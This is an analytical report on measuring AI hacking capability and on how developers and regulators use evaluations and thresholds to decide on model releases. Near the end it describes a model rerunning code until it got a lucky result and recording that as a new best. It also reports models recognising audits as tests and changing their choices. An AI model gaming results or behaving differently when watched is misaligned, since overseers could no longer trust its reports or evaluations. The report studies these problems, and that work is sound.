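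A negative gap also needs an explanation before anyone treats it as reassuring. The model may have refused tasks, or the evaluators may have used a poor scaffold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, as the US government alleged, the data may have contained few exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro eliminated most of Kimi K3's shortfall within three months, so a negative gap can also be a warning that a model could easily gain hacking skill.

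Epoch AI's method can't measure the gap for models that have a cyber score but too few other results for a general one, such as the early version of Mythos Preview. The method also scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the gaps can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other abilities over several years. They can still reveal a sudden jump, or show that one developer's models have moved from below expectation to above it.

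### How far behind was GLM-5.2?

CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It completed the assessment on July 8, about three weeks after the model's release.

The overall rating already combines cyber results with results from other fields. Four of its 15 benchmarks test hacking (ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench), so the six-month overall lag partly reflects the cyber ability a reader might want to compare it with. If CAISI gave its four fields equal weight, and if lags can be averaged, the other three fields would lag by about 6.7 months on average. This rough calculation suggests that the published figures slightly understate how much better GLM-5.2 did in cyber than in the other fields.

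Software engineering probably accounts for much of the difference. GLM-5.2 scored at least as high as Opus 4.6 on all five mathematics and science benchmarks, based on CAISI's May results for Opus 4.6. But it did much worse on PortBench, the private program-rewriting test. The two models are only roughly matched even in cyber, where GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 46%.

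UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also compares models, using 70 of the institute's narrow tasks, most of them below expert level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. The result held when UK AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the lag behind the frontier at 4.3 months.

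On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 went only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The four results support different claims:

| Evidence | Nearest match | Capability lag | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months | Ability across fields, including hacking |
| Cyber rating | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months | Skill at puzzles and exploits |
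| 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months | Skill at separate hacking tasks |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | Ability to carry out a long attack on an undefended network |

The four-month figure has the best support, because two institutes reached it with different tasks. The seven-month figure has weaker support because UK AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, although it found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

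If the longer lag is real, it points to a weakness that short tasks don't measure. Long attacks magnify small differences in skill for every model, so a model that matched Opus 4.6 at every step should also match it over the whole attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting it at step 12, with everything an attacker would have gained by then, would help distinguish these explanations.

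Equal token budgets also favour the more expensive model. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with $85 could buy almost twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2. The extra tokens might not help a model that has stalled on the range, but they would allow more attempts at short tasks. UK AISI also made no special effort to elicit the best performance from open-weight models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

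The lags don't show how far the frontier had moved since the matched model came out. Mythos Preview was only two months older than GLM-5.2, but it scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders need the lag in months to know when an ability will be freely available, and the difference in scores to know how much better the best closed models are.

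The lag in months and the gap in points can diverge on general tests too. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released from January 2026 trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its general index. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months. A recent jump by the closed models could explain the difference, because it would widen the gap in points without changing how long ago they passed the open models' level.

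Epoch AI's results also make it risky to conclude that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. However, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with an average lag of four months on the general index. The comparisons cover different models and periods, and Epoch AI's general index contains much less cyber. Either difference could explain the reversal.

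UK AISI's later tests suggest that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap was a reasonable guide. In July, it warned that the estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available cyber capability had risen.

### Disagreement within cybersecurity

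The ranking of the leading closed models, like GLM-5.2's lag, depends on the kind of cyber test. GPT-5.5 was about 5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on CAISI's security puzzles but 16.5 points behind on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview would lead by about six points if the two benchmarks had equal weight, and GPT-5.5 would lead only if the puzzles had more than about 77% of the weight.

UK AISI's tests show a similar pattern. On its expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI also found that the newer version of Mythos Preview did better on the cyber ranges. Given these results and those from ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was likely better at difficult or sustained attacks and about equal to GPT-5.5 on shorter tasks.

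A single cyber score would therefore be a poor guide for institutes with different concerns. An institute worried about novices getting help with routine hacking might care most about the short tasks, where the models perform about equally, while one worried about attacks on well-protected browsers should give more weight to ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 shows how a developer's choice of benchmark can affect how capable a model appears. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. CyberGym is poor evidence of a lead at this level. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated and that its instructions don't make it clear enough that a model must trigger the particular flaw described.

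Other tests still found GLM-5.3 to be a serious hacking tool. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but independent testing is consistent with their finding. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single completion shows that the model can carry out an attack, but not how reliably.

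### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of cyber tests. They published no overall rating, so their results can't show whether Kimi K3 was unusually weak at hacking for its general ability. The main results combine an exploit benchmark with a cyber range:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited for full control (of 41) | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) |
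|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |

The US lead comes partly from flaws that those models did not fully exploit. Full control earns all the available achievements, so the 20 flaws they fully exploited account for about 49 of the 76 points. The other 27 points came from the remaining 21 flaws, which were presumably harder and on which the US models collected just over half the achievements. Kimi K3 collected about a third of the achievements across all 41 flaws.

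The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's chart of cyber ability over time, using only its ExploitBench results, whereas the other models' ratings include more kinds of hacking. Item response theory allows this, but only by assuming that a model's skill at exploits is a fair guide to its skill at other kinds of hacking. GPT-5.5 would look well behind Mythos Preview if ExploitBench were the only evidence. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models, but a margin calculated from one benchmark probably doesn't include all the uncertainty about skills it doesn't test.

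The Last Ones is a partial check on ExploitBench, because it requires moving through a network as well as exploiting flaws. The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The claim that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models is therefore better supported than Kimi K3's exact position on the chart.

Small differences between scores from separate assessments call for more caution. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report and 24% in the joint assessment. The earlier score had a standard error of about one point, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and a change in how the institutes ran the test may be responsible. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint assessment, but the lead would appear to be 11 points if a reader used GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report.

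## How do developers and regulators use both in decisions about release?

UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's hacking skill, but its developer, Moonshot, decided whether to publish the model's weights. Developers usually make that decision. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for such decisions, and all of these frameworks cover cyberattacks.

### Capability thresholds for cyberattacks

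Developers set capability thresholds before they test a model, so that the result determines their response. In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum compares these thresholds with three alternatives. Compute thresholds, based on the computing power used in training, are the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much the model would contribute to a particular attack, which requires a realistic scenario. Most developers use capability thresholds for cyber, as a compromise between what matters and what they can measure.

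Two thresholds recur across the frameworks, though their wording varies a good deal between companies. A model crosses the first if it greatly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out whole attacks without human help. The right-hand column below, which is not from the Forum, gives the closest kind of test for some of the thresholds.

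| Developer | Threshold | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person could find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | A study of people working with the model on real software |
| Anthropic | The model greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No single test, because expected harm also depends on attackers and defences |
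| Meta (first of three) | The model takes over a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish | A hardened cyber range |

Even when a test closely matches a threshold, people can disagree about whether a result meets it. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of UK AISI's Zero Energy range comes close to Meta's threshold, but Meta's examples of best practice include a fully patched network, and Zero Energy lacked the latest security updates. A developer using Meta's wording could reasonably argue that the result falls short, while a critic could reasonably consider it close enough. The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what counts as best practice, or on how much help is "significant".

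The thresholds have gaps too. They mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't cover expert, well-resourced groups, who could do the most damage. It is also unclear how the thresholds apply to a model that gives a little help to many novices.

The Forum suggests starting with general evidence. A developer would first use training compute to decide which models need attention, then compare each of those with a reference model to see whether its general capability has changed in a way that matters for hacking. The cyber tests would begin only after this comparison. Like other general screens, this process could miss a small specialist model.

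### Anthropic's index and the pace of AI research

Anthropic instead uses a general score to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for this. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one faster.

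No benchmark measures that acceleration directly, but if it were happening, the general ability of new models should rise more quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check for this. It appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, published with the model). Anthropic fits the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own private ones. If a model can run with different amounts of reasoning, each setting counts as a separate model, and only the best setting goes into the trend.

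The scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, although both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Anthropic's private benchmarks may favour different skills. Also, only a few shared tests and models link the private results to the public ones, so an error in one of those links could shift Anthropic's models up or down relative to everyone else's. The index is therefore better for comparing Anthropic's models with one another than with OpenAI's.

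To look for acceleration, Anthropic chooses a date, called a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means ability is rising as fast as before, and a ratio of 2 means it is rising twice as fast. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

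An invented example shows how one set of scores can give such different answers. Suppose a developer releases six models at equal intervals, and they score 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 and 128. Each new model gains 4 points on the one before, except the last, which gains 12. For simplicity, we can draw one line from the first model to the breakpoint and another from there to the last model.

| Breakpoint | Gain per release before | Gain per release after | Slope ratio |
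|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Fourth model | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Fifth model | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

A late breakpoint raises the ratio because fewer ordinary releases dilute the jump. Anthropic's trend has the same weakness because it includes only the few models that advanced the company's frontier. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. With only one model after the jump, no choice of breakpoint could show whether the jump was a single large step or the start of a lasting acceleration.

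Anthropic intended the index mainly to rule out acceleration. If general ability isn't rising faster, AI is probably not speeding up the research much. If it is rising faster, someone has to use other evidence to find out why.

The company gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled its pace. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they credited human research. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the details are confidential. Some external reviewers did receive more information. Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself proved overstated when staff looked into them. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out.

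The third reason is that any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the slope can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This weakens the case against Mythos Preview, but it also makes the index less useful as a warning, because by the time the slope changes, the model responsible has been in use for months.

Finally, staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had risen by a factor of less than two, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as large a gain in productivity. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a 40-fold gain doubles progress when the power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then gives

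4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

or progress about 30% faster. This depends heavily on the assumed power. At 0.5, the same fourfold gain would be enough to double progress. The starting figure may also be too high, since METR suspects that staff overestimated their own productivity.

### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

General evidence influenced how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview internally. Early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff. Anthropic based its decision about public release on the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, such as organisations that maintain important software.

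The main evidence for this decision came from having Mythos Preview work on real software. The decision did not follow from a benchmark score, because the model had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Neither the general index nor a threshold set in advance required it, and Anthropic states that it did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly, although its scores were similar to those of Anthropic's restricted model. Sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out this contrast, according to Epoch AI. The harder tests that later separated the two models support Anthropic's caution, but an outsider with only the early benchmark results could not have predicted which model would be restricted.

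A model crosses CB-1, the first formal threshold for biology, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed it, but applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway, including filters that monitor conversations. A developer willing to do this doesn't need to settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

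The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview's help. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently devise largely feasible ones. The company concluded that the model was below CB-2. It also conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the policy, many models already gave significant help to the people the threshold describes, and said it would probably revise the wording.

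By September, a model met the threshold only if it could replace the scarce experts whose absence now prevents people from developing such weapons. The new definition is clearer about the danger that concerns Anthropic. It is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it after acknowledging that models could already meet a literal reading of the old one. A threshold the developer can reword in this way is a weaker commitment than it first appears.

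### From restricted access to general release

Two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a more capable model to everyone. The public version, Claude Fable 5, was the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, as with the later 5.1 pair. Between April and June, therefore, the safeguards changed rather than the danger of the underlying model. Anthropic described Mythos 5's research abilities as on the expected trend and well below those of its own engineers.

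Outside testing supported this conclusion but could not prove it. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but the tasks were not hard enough. From this and other evidence, it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had the same problem measuring time horizons in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

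For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic no longer ran its old automated tests of AI research. The model scored 161.98 on the index (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), compared with 160.73 for the previous leader, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic noticed that its newer models were all above the old trend line by about the same amount, and inferred that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress had continued at the old pace.

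Anthropic rates hacking ability on its own scale, in a separate document that it uses to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act. A Tier 1 model gives useful help with known kinds of attack but still needs people to run a large operation. A Tier 2 model works completely autonomously, develops new attack methods and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, mainly because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack. It still added further safeguards to Fable 5.1 because the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

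A different test did produce a score in the Tier 2 range. It measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both are sound reasons to distrust the score, but they would apply equally to a low score. A developer that gives such reasons only after a high score is no longer using the test as a threshold. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by stating beforehand which results would count and replacing the test before it saturated.

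### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 with the same division of access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The main dispute about the release was over AI research, where Anthropic again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold.

METR provided two kinds of evidence, the first of which was a short assessment of Mythos 5.2 itself. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this finding mostly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was not certain.

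The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studied the company's research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in his newsletter post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's central estimate was that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. He argues that Anthropic should therefore have treated the threshold as crossed.

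Anthropic's test is a sustained doubling caused by AI. If METR was measuring the same thing, its central estimate is just below that threshold and its upper estimate is well above it. A company that acts only when a doubling is more likely than not could wait, but one that wants an early warning should act when a doubling is plausible. Anthropic has said that it wants this threshold to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop, so if that means it wants an early warning, Mowshowitz has the better argument.

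METR's review of an earlier decision supports the same conclusion. In August, Anthropic assessed the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

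The argument also returned to whether Anthropic's index showed a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration in progress. After a jump, each new model should be about the same distance above the old trend line, whereas with an acceleration the distance should keep growing. In September, Anthropic found that the distance was steady. By November there were more data, including data on models that Anthropic had not released, and METR rejected the idea that a jump alone explained them.

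In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data well. In this fit, part of the rise is a single step, and the remaining acceleration is smaller than a doubling. The fit was made by eye to a handful of points, so it shows only that a smaller acceleration is possible.

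A faster rise in scores may also have a cause other than AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running series that began in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance at the time. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have just begun large-scale reasoning training later.

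The public scores can't show which explanation is right because both predict the same slope. Internal evidence might, for example by showing which advances depended on AI. METR saw much of that evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that even people who had read the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

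### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

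The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets what the company calls critical capability levels. Its tests have an alert threshold below the critical level, which should be triggered early enough that a model can't pass the critical level before the next round of testing. When models improve faster, the company has to widen the gap between the two or test more often, so a general measure of progress is useful even if no decision about a particular model depends on it.

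| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General signal for a new assessment | A model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | A new frontier model, or an update with unexpectedly large gains | A new frontier model, or a material gain in performance |
| Main domain evidence | Automated tests, trials with people, expert testing and internal use | Automated tests first, then closer study by experts | Early warning tests with alert thresholds |
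| Who makes the call | The company's Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

All three companies choose which models to test by looking for new or clearly better ones, rather than by using a fixed score on a general index. This criterion is less precise but less likely to miss a model that should be tested. They then use the domain evidence to decide which safeguards the model needs.

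In all three designs, a low score on the first-stage automated test is evidence that a model is below a threshold. Once the test is saturated and every new model scores high, it no longer provides that evidence, so every new model goes on to the next stage, where people study it more closely. That stage costs more and depends more on judgement, and in each company an employee or an internal body makes the final decision about what it shows.

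### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act also works in stages and starts with a general signal. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risk of severe, large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice specifies four risks to examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

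Training compute has two advantages over a benchmark index as a first stage. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can prepare the tests in advance. Compute also can't saturate or leak into the training data. But the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of compute, and a company can gain some of a stronger model's abilities with little compute by training on that model's outputs.

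The law can correct the threshold's errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it doesn't pose such risks, and the European Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. A small specialized model could still be missed, because the Act's second stage applies only to general-purpose models.

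US rules are harder to describe because the main test is secret. Alongside the White House's voluntary framework, the government was due to have a classified benchmarking process by August 2026. The name suggests a set of cyber tests with fixed scoring, but the public doesn't know which tests the process includes, what score would cause concern, or how much weight officials give to a model's general ability.

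Secrecy keeps the tasks in this kind of test out of training data and avoids revealing to attackers which models are best at what. But outsiders then can't tell whether the tests are already saturated. When CAISI publishes an assessment, by contrast, readers can see which benchmarks it used and that it has retired Cybench. Evaluators could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many there are, what skills they cover and how far the best models are from a perfect score.

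### When the tests no longer decide

Mowshowitz's broader complaint about Anthropic's system cards is that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, and he agrees with the one on biology for Mythos 5.2, but he objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have led to a different decision.

In one biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Feasibility scores stayed low, with no team above 3 out of 10. Without a limit on either measure, Anthropic could decide that almost any combination of the two was below the threshold. If each model improves only a little on the last, there may never be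 an obvious moment to stop.

Exceeding a numerical threshold doesn't settle the question either. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221, and it exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks. Anthropic regards such results as necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous level of skill, and bases its view of CB-2 mainly on experts' reports. That is defensible, because written tests have predicted laboratory work poorly. But it means that high scores could not have shown the model to be dangerous, although low scores could have shown it to be safe.

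Anthropic concedes much of the criticism. In April it said that its conclusions relied increasingly on subjective judgement, and that it was less confident in its view on AI research than it had been for any earlier model. It mainly replies that judgement can be well informed. Hundreds of hours of use in real research can reveal weaknesses that a short test with a clear answer does not, such as a failure to check important claims. In one case, Mythos Preview reran identical code many times until it got a lucky measurement, then recorded that as a new best.

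Staff judgments are evidence, but they come from people with a stake in the outcome who don't always agree. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not hold those discussions.

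Anthropic has also responded by building harder tests. In CoBench, a model receives the code, logs and messages from a past moment in the company's own systems and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic has said that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, which no current model does. The test is closer to that work than a general index is, and the specific threshold means Anthropic's prediction can be shown to be wrong.

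Anthropic didn't take the results entirely at face value. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the model scored lower because it had cut its investigations short. That may be right, but with a harder test, evaluators again have to ask whether they have elicited the model's full capability.

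METR is having similar trouble. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published little on whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

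Outside review is a partial remedy. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic about the July models, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. But Anthropic chose what to redact, and it could review and edit METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card before METR signed off on the final text. Readers get a second opinion from people who saw the evidence, but they can't check that opinion themselves.
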